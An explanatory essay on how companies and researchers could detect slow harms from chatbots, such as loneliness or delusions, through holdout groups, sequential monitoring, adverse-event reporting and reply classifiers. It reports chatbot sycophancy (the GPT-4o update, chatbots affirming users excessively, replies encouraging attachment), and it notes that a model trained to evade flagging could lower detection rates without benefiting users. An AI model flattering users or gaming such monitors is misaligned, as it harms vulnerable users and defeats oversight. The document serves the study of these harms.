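Companies have a serious argument for releasing models quickly. If a model helps people, every month of delay deprives them of a month of that help. Real use also reveals faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI calls its version of this argument iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that AI is developing through a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. An earlier OpenAI post says that a gradual transition also gives people and institutions time to adapt and to write regulations.

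There is good evidence that real use reveals faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, though it had been through the existing tests. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. Similarly, a few days of public use exposed faults in the GPT-4o update that the company's own checks had missed.

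In both cases, however, people could see the fault in what the model did. A slow harm to users may not be visible there. If a chatbot makes people slightly lonelier over a year, its individual replies can all look fine, and its users may be lonely for many other reasons. Releasing the model to everyone makes the harm harder to find because it removes the comparison group. Restoring an old model also doesn't restore the friendships that users neglected in the meantime.

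OpenAI's post presents the caution over GPT-2 as the product of an outdated view, in which powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting its history, as Fortune (2025) reported, and argued that the post favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The GPT-2 report supports him on the history. It describes using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is very close to iterative deployment. His point about evidence matters more for slow harms, because nobody can have incontrovertible evidence at launch of a harm that takes a year to develop. A company that followed such a rule would never delay a release because of such a harm.

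Detecting rare harms takes a huge number of users, though not all of them, which gives advocates of fast release a better argument. Detecting a 20% rise in psychosis requires 1.6 million person-years in each group, which one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users would accumulate in about seven weeks. That would be enough if the effect appeared quickly and somebody recorded who fell ill.

Waiting has a limited downside. If four equally large regions get a model at three-month intervals, the average user waits four and a half months longer than under an immediate release. The delay postpones any good or damage the model would do. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that delaying some groups purely to measure an effect is unethical unless there is genuine uncertainty about whether the intervention helps. There is clearly such uncertainty about how chatbots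 affect loneliness. The same article considers a stepped wedge a valid choice when a phased release is inevitable and its main purpose is to deliver the benefits. A company that is short of computing capacity may have to phase a release anyway, and choosing the order at random would not lengthen the average wait.

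## Holdout groups

A random-order rollout loses its comparison group when the last region gets the model. To study slower effects, a company can withhold the product, or part of it, from a randomly chosen group for a year or more after everyone else has it. Technology companies call this a holdout group. Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps one group of users out of all of them to measure the cumulative effect of its changes, according to Collis's slides for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

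### How a holdout differs from other comparisons

An A/B test usually lasts days or weeks and ends when the company launches the winning version. A holdout continues after the launch, so it can detect changes that build up. Suppose a chatbot gets twenty updates, each of which raises loneliness by 0.005 SD. By the usual sample-size formula, an A/B test of one update would need about 627,000 people per group to detect its effect. A group kept off all twenty updates would end up 0.1 SD less lonely than other users. Detecting that difference would take about 1,600 people per group.

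The outcome a holdout measures matters as much as how long it runs. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that companies that choose updates by A/B test end up selecting models that keep people coming back. A ten-year holdout would have the same flaw if the company measured only how much people used the product.

People on a waiting list know they are waiting, which can affect how they feel. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin discusses a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. Over four weeks, users' symptoms improved relative to those of people on a waiting list. But some research suggests that waiting lists make symptoms worse, perhaps because it is stressful to know about help you can't have yet. A holdout avoids this problem if its members don't know what they are missing.

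Deactivation experiments can miss harm that a holdout would detect, because stopping use may not reverse it. Suppose a chatbot adds 0.02 SD to someone's loneliness for as long as they use it, and a further 0.04 SD for each year of use because friendships lapse. After three years, users are 0.14 SD lonelier than they would have been without it. A two-week deactivation experiment would measure only 0.02 SD, because friendships take longer than that to rebuild. A holdout that began when these people first tried to sign up would measure the full 0.14 SD.

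### What a company can withhold

| Withheld | What held-out people have instead | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chatbot | Rival chatbots, search engines, other people or nothing | The effect of offering this chatbot |
| One feature, such as memory or voice | The same chatbot without that feature | The effect of the feature |
| A newer model | The same chatbot running an older model | The effect of the update |

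A holdout group can show whether using a chatbot is harmful only if its members go without the whole chatbot. Withholding a feature or a newer model measures the difference between two versions. If the old model raises loneliness by 0.10 SD and the new one raises it by 0.11 SD, people kept on the old model will be 0.01 SD less lonely than people using the new one. The company could truthfully report that its update made almost no difference, even though both models increase loneliness.

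Comparing versions is still useful for deciding what to change. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. Switching memory off for a random group of users could show whether it does, without taking the chatbot away from anyone.

Keeping people on an older model works only if that model stays the same. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts on experiments that test how AI changes people's performance. One expert described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. The paper suggests that companies should guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study.

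### Long experiments at Google and Facebook

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether people who saw many poor advertisements gradually learned to ignore all advertisements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments that usually lasted about three months. A simple comparison of clicks would not have worked, because people who see more advertisements have more to click on, and small seasonal changes in that immediate effect could hide the slower change in habits.

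The team solved this by showing both groups identical advertisements once the experiment ended, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before. They found lasting changes after a wide variety of treatments, which means that ending a treatment does not always reverse its effect.

Waiting until the end meant having no results for months, so the team also drew a new random group of ordinary users each day and showed them the experimental advertisements for that day only. People who had been in the experiment for weeks saw the same advertisements, so the difference between the two groups showed how much habits had changed so far. In ten experiments, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

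The changes in habits were large on phones, and Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and colleagues (2015) say the cut benefited both users and the business, whereas short tests might have favoured showing more advertisements. They also describe a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, and suggest that their method could work outside advertising.

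A chatbot company could copy the daily comparison by giving a new model to a fresh random group for one day, then asking that group and people who had used the model for six months the same question about loneliness. Both groups would have used the same model that day, so any difference would come from the earlier months. The company would have to survey people about loneliness, which is harder than counting clicks automatically, as Google could.

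Facebook has run a much longer experiment, keeping a random group of users almost free of advertisements since 2013. It assigns users to the group when they create an account and doesn't tell them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) puts the group at 0.5% of users. That was about 14.5 million of Facebook's 2.9 billion users in 2022.

In spring 2022 the researchers surveyed 13,449 users from this group and 39,717 ordinary users, in 13 countries. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a sum of money, between $5 and $100 in the United States. Each answer had a 2% chance of becoming a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

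The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook, and the median user with them wanted $31.04. This gap could easily be due to chance, though the survey would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more. Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on the site, yet valued it about as highly. This is a reason not to use time spent to judge whether a product is good for people.

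The price someone puts on Facebook is also a poor measure of well-being. A person who can't stop using the site may demand a lot of money to give it up even if it makes them miserable. The survey covered only people active in the previous month, so it missed anyone who had already left because of the advertisements. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and another had worked there during the study.

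Collis's slides say the researchers “stumbled upon” this experiment, which Facebook ran to check that its systems were working. It had existed for nine years before they used it to study users' welfare. With samples this large, they could have detected an effect of ads on mood as small as about 0.03 SD by adding one question to the survey, ignoring the survey's weighting. A holdout therefore does little to help detect harms sooner unless somebody regularly surveys its members about their well-being.

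Short experiments can also badly underestimate long-term effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music streaming service, in which advertisements put listeners off about three times as much as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

### What AI companies have disclosed

No AI company appears to have disclosed a long-term holdout that measured well-being. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) studied about 2,000 users of the company's chatbot, Claude. Their well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so it can't show how they would have felt without Claude.

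OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking*, published in August 2026, describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students, run by researchers at Bocconi University in Italy with OpenAI's economists. The experiment randomised which students got ChatGPT, but the outcome was the quality of one university assignment. These studies show that AI companies can survey their users about well-being and help to randomise access. A holdout would do both, for much longer.

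### When held-out people use a rival

A company can withhold only its own chatbot, so people in a holdout group can still use others. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried about this in their own experiments. One pointed out that people in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Even in the AI deactivation trial, which paid people to comply, 19% of those who finished in the fourteen-day group had broken the rules. In a year-long holdout without payments, many more would probably use another chatbot.

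Suppose that using any chatbot raises loneliness by 0.06 SD, and that everyone offered the company's chatbot uses it. If half the held-out people use a rival chatbot, their group's average loneliness rises by 0.03 SD, and the two groups differ by only 0.03 SD. This effect, which statisticians call dilution, halves the difference and so quadruples the required sample, from about 4,400 people per group to about 17,400.

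Researchers can correct the estimate by dividing the observed difference by the difference in chatbot use:

effect of use = 0.03 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.06 SD

The correction gives the right effect on average but does not restore the lost precision. With 4,400 people per group, the observed difference has a margin of error of about 0.04 SD, and the correction doubles this to 0.08 SD by dividing by 0.5. An estimate of 0.06 SD would then be compatible with no effect.

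The correction also assumes that assignment is random and affects loneliness only by changing whether people use a chatbot, so it fails if being refused the product upsets them. It further assumes that nobody takes up a rival chatbot just because they were refused, and that one person's use does not affect another person's loneliness.

The correction also requires rival chatbots to have the same effect as the one withheld. If the rival raises loneliness by 0.10 SD, the held-out group's average rises by 0.05 SD. The observed difference is then 0.01 SD, and the correction gives 0.02 SD, a third of the true effect of the company's chatbot.

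Even if every assumption holds, the corrected figure applies only to people whose use depended on the company's offer. People who went straight to a rival may be the most attached to chatbots, and the experiment doesn't measure how chatbots affect them.

### Encouraging use, and randomising whole groups

Researchers can also randomly encourage some people to use a chatbot without restricting anyone's access. For example, they might offer a free subscription to half of a group of people who rarely use AI. The same correction turns the difference in loneliness between the two halves into an estimate of the effect of use.

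But offering a free subscription changes few people's behaviour. If 60% of those offered it use a chatbot, compared with 40% of the others, a 0.06 SD effect of chatbot use produces a difference of only 0.012 SD between the groups. Detecting that difference requires about 109,000 people per group, which is feasible for a company with a billion users but not for most universities. The subscription may also cheer people up because it is a gift, whether or not they use it.

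The French trial of daily AI conversations was close to this design, since it randomised a request that people were free to ignore. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* points out that experiments on starting to use AI will become harder as non-users grow scarce. Researchers could still encourage people to use a chatbot less, for example with random reminders to take a break.

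None of these designs captures spillovers if researchers assign individuals, because held-out people still live among users. Randomising whole schools or towns can capture them. Suppose that an education authority gives chatbot accounts to all pupils in some randomly chosen schools, half the pupils in others and none in the rest. These are invented average distress scores, where higher is worse:

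| Pupils with accounts | Average among pupils with one | Average among pupils without one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | – |
| Half | 48 | 47 |
| None | – | 44 |

Within the half-access schools, pupils with accounts score 1 point higher on distress than pupils without them (48 − 47). But the pupils without accounts score 3 points higher than pupils in schools where nobody has one (47 − 44), which is the spillover. Giving everyone accounts raises distress by 6 points (50 − 44), six times the effect that an ordinary holdout within the half-access schools would show.

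Schools would have trouble enforcing this, since pupils can use other chatbots at home. A company could block its service across a town, but residents could still use rival services, and some would work or study elsewhere. The results would therefore need the same correction for dilution, and group designs also require larger samples.

### What people would otherwise do

Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would be doing without it. In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people spent 15 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while YouTube and sitting alone did not reduce it. The chatbot was therefore better than YouTube and about the same as talking to a stranger, but it might have looked harmful compared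 with an evening with friends, which the experiment did not test.

Tappin makes a similar point about a study in *Science* that found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The humans were mostly advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Friends and spouses may flatter people more than strangers do, so the finding does not show that people hear more flattery than they would without chatbots.

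Tappin says researchers should judge what chatbots do to society by comparing them with whatever people would otherwise have done. A holdout makes this comparison without guesswork, because held-out people choose their own alternatives. But correcting for dilution changes the comparison. In the earlier example, 0.03 SD is the effect of one company offering its chatbot when rivals exist, and 0.06 SD is the effect of using a chatbot instead of none. The company needs the smaller figure to judge its own release, while a government considering rules for all chatbots needs the larger one.

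Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If half of users would otherwise be alone and become 0.10 SD less lonely, while the other half would otherwise see friends and become 0.10 SD lonelier, the average effect is zero. Researchers could detect this by asking people how they usually spend their evenings before assigning them to groups, and by registering in advance a comparison between people who are usually alone and people who usually see friends.

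The alternatives to chatbots may get worse as chatbots spread. Tappin suggests that the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot. A person in the holdout group would then be lonely too, so a chatbot that had made friends less available could look harmless or even helpful. Randomising whole towns would reduce this problem, provided that few residents turned to rival chatbots.

### Ethical objections

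Holdouts deny some people a product that may help them. For common outcomes such as loneliness, the holdout group can be small. A group of 17,400 would be about one in 69,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, and nobody yet knows whether they would be better or worse off without the product. The objection is stronger for rare outcomes, which require larger groups. Detecting a 20% rise in psychosis would mean withholding the product from about 1.6 million people for a year.

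Before randomly choosing a holdout group, a company should exclude people who clearly benefit from the product, such as blind people who use a chatbot to read documents. It should also give everyone safety fixes. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, greatly improved ChatGPT's replies on the company's mental health test. Leaving some users on the earlier version for a year, just to learn whether better replies made people healthier, would be very hard to defend. If everyone gets the safety fixes, the holdout can measure only the effects of the company's other changes.

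Consent is a harder problem. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, they had reduced the number of emotional posts in people's feeds to see whether users' own posts would become more positive or negative. The effects were tiny, but nobody had asked the users for specific permission. After a public outcry, the journal, *PNAS*, published an expression of concern.

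Defenders of such experiments reply that companies routinely change their products for everyone without asking, and that this is no more respectful than testing a change on a few people first. This is a good argument for testing changes a company would make anyway, but a weaker one for the 2012 experiment, in which researchers set out to alter people's emotions without telling them. Companies may also have learned from the outcry to keep their experiments private, which would not protect anyone.

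Asking for consent makes the results less reliable, because only volunteers take part and people who know they are missing something may answer differently. As a reasonable compromise, the company could ask users whether it may vary their features over the coming year, without saying who will get what, and tell them afterwards. This could work for withholding memory or giving some users an older model. But users would notice if they had no chatbot at all, and Paskov and colleagues report that experimenters often can't conceal from people whether they are using AI.

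Children can't give full consent, so researchers would need their parents' permission as well as the children's own agreement. OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, on 18 August 2026 and planned to finish in most countries within about two weeks. According to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), OpenAI opened applications on 8 September for $5 million in grants to study how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. By then it was too late for grant holders to randomise who got the new version first.

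Withholding extra protections from teenagers would have raised the same objection as withholding a safety fix. A more acceptable trial would recruit families whose children do not yet use chatbots and offer half of the parents, chosen at random, help with delaying chatbot use for another year. This would be an encouragement design, because every family could still make its own choice.

A holdout also needs rules for stopping early. If people with the chatbot are clearly better off, the company can end the holdout by giving everyone access. If they are worse off, giving everyone access would expose more people to the harm. The rules should therefore specify in advance what the company will change for its other users, who may number more than a billion. Since those changes could be expensive, an independent board should see the results and make the decision.

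Stopping too early can produce the wrong answer. In the study of school phone pouches, the effect on pupils' well-being was negative in the first year and positive in the second. A board could reasonably wait through a small early change in average mood, but it should act much sooner on a rise in suicide attempts.

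## Pre-registered monitoring

A holdout needs a stopping rule, and other sources of user data need similar rules. In pre-registered monitoring, a company or regulator publishes the outcomes it will track, its analysis plan, its schedule and its alarm thresholds before the data arrive. Monitoring can run without a comparison group, but then it can show only that something has changed among users, not that a model caused the change. An alarm from such monitoring doesn't end the detection lag, but researchers can use it to decide when to start a proper study and what to look for.

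The plan has to name the outcomes, such as the score on a particular loneliness questionnaire, and the data source, such as a monthly survey of randomly chosen users. It also has to fix the baseline, because a company that picks one afterwards can choose an unusually bad month and report an improvement. It then sets the schedule for looking at the data, the statistical test and the result that counts as an alarm. Finally, the plan commits the company to a response. OpenAI had to weigh its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 just before launch, which is a bad time to decide how much a warning should count.

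Such plans are rare even in medicine. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. Trials of digital mental health tools often neglect harms too. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* describes a review of 23 such trials, only 26% of which reported the number of adverse events in their main findings.

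### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

Suppose a company tests every week for a year whether its users have become lonelier, and counts any result below the usual 5% level as an alarm. If nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93, or 93%

This assumes each test uses only that week's data. If the company adds each week's answers to all the earlier ones, the tests overlap and the chance falls to about 32%, still more than six times the intended 5%.

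The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, which gives each a significance level of about 0.1%. A weekly difference then has to be 3.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and detecting the same effect in a single week takes about 2.2 times as many people. Testing each week separately also ignores the data from other weeks, so it might miss a small rise that would be obvious over six months.

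### Tests that can run indefinitely

A sequential test lets researchers check the data as often as they like without raising the false-alarm rate above a set limit. They can build one by imagining a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing is wrong.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at most 20% of users often feel lonely. For each randomly chosen user who answers the survey, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.4 if the user is often lonely and by 0.9 if not. If exactly 20% are often lonely, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Someone who has $1 on average can have $20 at most one time in 20. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the whole game, so the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. The company can therefore check the total after every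 answer and raise an alarm when it reaches $20. If 30% of users are often lonely, that takes a little over 110 answers on average.

A long quiet period can make this simple version slow to detect a later rise. If the share stays at 20% for the first 500 people, the gambler typically has a small fraction of a cent left and has to win back the losses before a rise triggers an alarm. Betting less while losing helps, and so does restarting the test whenever the company releases a new model. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Six tests a year at 5% each have a 26% chance of producing at least one, so the plan should divide the 5% among the expected tests.

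### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried sequential testing on public complaints, questions and stories about ChatGPT. They collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. They wanted to detect changes in how people used ChatGPT without guessing every topic in advance.

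An OpenAI model converted each post into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct such lists from a limited set of features. In the main analysis, it had 128 features but could use only four per post, which pushes the features towards recognisable topics. A language model read examples and gave each feature a name, such as "login problems".

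Looking back over the three years, the researchers found that the share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

The 13 May date is imprecise because the statistical model allowed trends to change only at twelve OpenAI release dates, and the neighbouring ones were 10 January and 30 July 2024. A rise that began in April, when OpenAI was rolling out ChatGPT's memory feature, could therefore appear to start on 13 May. Dai and colleagues mention the memory release and do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the increase.

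They then simulated monitoring the forum in real time, using only the posts available at each date. The simulation began with 64 features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts. It learned a new set whenever the old one became noticeably worse at describing new posts, which happened in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. For each feature on a watch list, the null hypothesis (the claim the gambler bets against) was:

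average share of new posts with the feature ≤ 1.05 × its average share in earlier posts

The researchers allowed a 10% chance of a false alert across the whole watch list. With three features on the list, each gets a third of that, so the gambler's money has to reach $30 instead of $10. The 10% limit covers the entire period since the list last changed, no matter how often the researchers check. At the $30 threshold, the test raised an alert about "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant" on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after GPT-4o's release and about six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

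### How good the Reddit warning was

The researchers picked the therapy feature by hand, already knowing the outcome. They also calculated that under a stricter correction, for monitoring all 64 features, the alert would have come on 17 December 2024, so choosing the feature in hindsight gained them only seven weeks. But anyone monitoring all 64 would have received other alerts as well. Posts thanking ChatGPT became more common at about the same time, and someone would have had to decide which increase deserved attention. The 10% limit applies only to false alerts, so it does not limit true alerts about unimportant changes.

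The quality of the features mattered more. With the features learned from the first 16 weeks, the therapy test never raised an alert, even when it was the only one running. The September 2023 set had a broader feature for medical and psychological advice, which would have raised an alert between December 2024 and May 2025, depending on how many features were on the list. The early warning therefore depended on the April 2024 update, which happened to produce a clear therapy feature a few weeks before GPT-4o came out.

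It is also debatable how far ahead of public knowledge the alert was. Dai and colleagues measure its lead against OpenAI's public response to the problem, but they note that the company's August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o already had a section on emotional reliance. They also cite a *Washington Post* article about people using chatbots for therapy, published on 25 October 2024, four days before the alert. The alert would have added evidence that this use was growing, which individual stories could not provide.

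Reddit's users are younger, whiter, more educated and more often male than the general population. This affects estimates of a trend less than estimates of a level, provided that the mix of users stays the same. A few prolific posters can't explain the trend, because about half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time. A bigger problem is that people post about what seems worth posting. The share of posts on one topic can also rise because people post less about other topics. If a fifth of all other posts disappeared, the share about therapy would rise by about a quarter, enough to trigger an alert eventually. The actual increase was more than fourfold, so a decline in other topics can explain only a small part of it.

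Above all, the posts measure engagement, not harm. About 20% of the therapy posts were also personal stories about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An increase in therapy posts might therefore mean that more people were getting help.

The alert would have been most useful as a prompt for a trial. The French trial of daily AI conversations took about seven months from registration to working paper. If researchers had registered a similar trial within days of the October 2024 alert, they might have had results by June 2025, fourteen months before the French trial reported its own.

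### Drug and vaccine surveillance

Regulators have monitored medicines for decades by combining three kinds of evidence, the quickest of which is voluntary reports of adverse events. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* defines an adverse event as any unwanted medical occurrence that follows the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. In the United States, doctors, manufacturers and patients can send reports about vaccines to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS).

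Disproportionality statistics then pick out unusual combinations of product and event. Suppose a database has 200 reports about one drug, 20 of which mention a disturbed heart rhythm, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 2,000 of which do. The proportional reporting ratio is:

(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 100,000) = 10% ÷ 2% = 5

A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the result passes a basic check against chance. The ratio doesn't measure risk, because nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble, and a news story about a side effect can raise it.

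Linked health records help with both problems. They combine each person's prescriptions or vaccinations with later diagnoses, including those nobody thought to report. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink has done this since 1990, and its researchers apply sequential tests to weekly data on new vaccines.

Surveillance worked quickly for RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in vaccinated infants, 12 of whom had fallen ill within a week of a dose. At the normal rate of about 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, about 15 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after the 1.5 million doses given. But voluntary reports usually capture only some of the cases that occur, so the true number was probably higher.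 On 16 July, less than eleven months after licensing, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending use, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. A later study comparing sick and healthy infants confirmed a sharp rise in risk in the two weeks after the first dose.

The painkiller Vioxx took much longer. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with a placebo. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. In November 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients had already reported roughly four times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials in *The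 Lancet* and concluded that the evidence of harm was already clear by the end of 2000. Most of the delay therefore came from disagreement about what the data meant. Agreeing in advance how many extra heart attacks would require action might have shortened it.

### What carries over to chatbots

Delusions about a chatbot are a little like the bowel condition, because they are rare and distinctive enough for a psychiatrist or relative to suspect a connection. Loneliness and depression are more like heart attacks, which are so common that nobody could tell which cases a chatbot had caused. Voluntary reports would be nearly useless for finding a small increase in them, so researchers would need surveys with a comparison group.

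Exposure is much harder to establish for chatbots than for medicines. A vaccination record lists the product, dose and date, but medical files rarely mention chatbots, let alone the model or the hours of use. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that psychiatrists take a "technological history" by asking which systems a patient uses, for how long and how late at night, whether the patient has become attached to one, and what happens when the patient stops. Improvement after stopping is evidence that the chatbot contributed, but not proof, since a manic episode can end by itself.

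Disproportionality statistics would also work less well for chatbots than for drugs. A drug database covers thousands of products with different effects, so a problem with one stands out against the rest. There are only a few major chatbots, and they behave similarly. If all of them doubled the risk of delusions, reports about each would contain about the same proportion of delusions, and every ratio would be close to 1.

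### Public reporting schemes

Several groups want the public to be able to report harm from chatbots. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and clinicians report side effects. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to health professionals, users and relatives. Relatives are important because someone with a delusion is unlikely to report it as one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says the designers of such a scheme have to specify which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who sees the results.

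A reporting scheme can collect thousands of reports and still achieve little if nobody acts on the patterns in them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. VAERS staff look for patterns in the reports and investigate them. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by patterns across complaints. They propose a scheme like VAERS for AI, which would specify beforehand the results that trigger action. As of June 2026, they knew of no such scheme in mainstream use.

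Without a purpose-built monitoring scheme, companies learn about faults mostly from complaints that spread online. ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 was funny, easy to reproduce and visible to nearly everyone, unlike a fault that affects a few vulnerable people over several months.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) sets out assumptions under which reports can also show which groups suffer most. Suppose people aged 18 to 24 make up 20% of a chatbot's users but 35% of those who report a psychotic episode. They are over-represented by a factor of 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75. If their ratio of reports to actual episodes is at most 1.25 times the average for all users, their true rate of episodes is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

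The researchers' method tests such over-representation sequentially as reports arrive. But the 1.25 is an assumption that cannot be tested with the reports. Psychosis also often begins in early adulthood, so even if the 1.25 is correct, young users would have more episodes than older ones without any effect from chatbots. The method is better suited to outcomes that cannot happen without the product, such as a chatbot giving instructions for self-harm.

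### Classifiers for risky replies

In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, say that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring AI used in health. A company can also scan its chatbot's replies automatically. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft describe detectors they built for eight kinds of behaviour, including claiming to be conscious, encouraging attachment, offering to replace human relationships and promising unconditional agreement. The detectors flag the chatbot's replies, not its users, because the same affectionate sentence may be harmless to one person and harmful to another.

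The most accurate version works in two stages. A low-compute classifier screens every reply, and a language model then checks the ones flagged as suspicious. On test replies labelled by a person, an average of 86% of the system's final flags were correct, and it found 76% of the risky behaviour. On a sample of ordinary conversations, screening cut the number of language-model checks by 97%, which makes the system practical to run continuously.

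Akpinar and colleagues also tried the detectors on conversations from a study of delusions. When one reply contained one of the behaviours, the next reply was about four to seven times as likely as usual to contain it too. Runs of the same behaviour may be more informative than single flags because, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the risk seems to build up over days or weeks.

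These results warrant caution because one person labelled all the test replies and most of the training data came from staged conversations. In ordinary conversations, the two-stage system flagged 1.5% of replies, while the language model alone flagged 0.4%. These rates are also hard to reconcile, because the system is supposed to count a flag only when the language model agrees.

More importantly, nobody has yet shown that these behaviours predict what happens to users, as the Microsoft team acknowledges. Ordinary flattery is not among the eight, so the detectors might have missed the GPT-4o update altogether. And if a company trained its models to avoid being flagged, the rate could fall without any benefit to users. Classifiers are best for noticing within days that a new model behaves differently, but researchers would still need surveys to establish whether the difference matters.

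### Separate baselines for different ages

An average over all users can hide harm to a small group. Suppose that 1% of users of every age show signs of dependence on a chatbot, and that an update doubles the rate among teenagers, who make up 5% of users. The overall rate rises from 1% to only 1.05% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2%). With the Reddit study's 5% tolerance, that increase would never count as a change.

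*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes a separate baseline for each of six life stages, from early childhood to old age. It notes that longer sessions might be a sign of healthy interest in adults but of dependence in adolescents. Vaccine surveillance offers a precedent. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, soon after COVID-19 vaccinations began, but only later analysis of VAERS reports by age and sex showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

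Separate baselines for six groups require an adequate sample from each, and the false-alarm limit has to cover six times as many tests. A plan should therefore include only the groups that there is a specific reason to worry about. Williams and Scurrell would also respond according to severity instead of waiting for a certain number of incidents, which makes sense for suicide attempts but not for small changes in mood. They acknowledge that it would still be difficult to separate the effects of AI from those of everything else in people's lives, or the effects of age from those of generation.

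### An example plan for a new model

This hypothetical plan combines monitoring with a holdout. Before releasing a new chatbot model, a company recruits a million adult users who agree to let it vary which model they get. Half are aged 18 to 24 and half are older.

| Item | What the company publishes before release |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new model make adults lonelier or more depressed than the old one within six months? |
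| Groups | In each age band, chance assigns half the volunteers to the new model and half to a fixed version of the old one. Everyone gets urgent safety fixes. |
| Outcomes | Average scores on two named questionnaires, one for loneliness and one for depression |
| Data source | A survey that each volunteer answers once, with 4,000 answers a month from each group in each age band |
| Baseline | Answers from volunteers of the same age band using the old model in the same months |
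| Schedule | Six analyses, one at the end of each month, using all answers so far |
| Test and alarm | A worse average score with the new model and a p-value below 0.0021 |
| Severe events | Users, relatives and clinicians can report psychosis, mania or suicide attempts. Independent clinicians review each report within three days and can raise an alarm themselves. |
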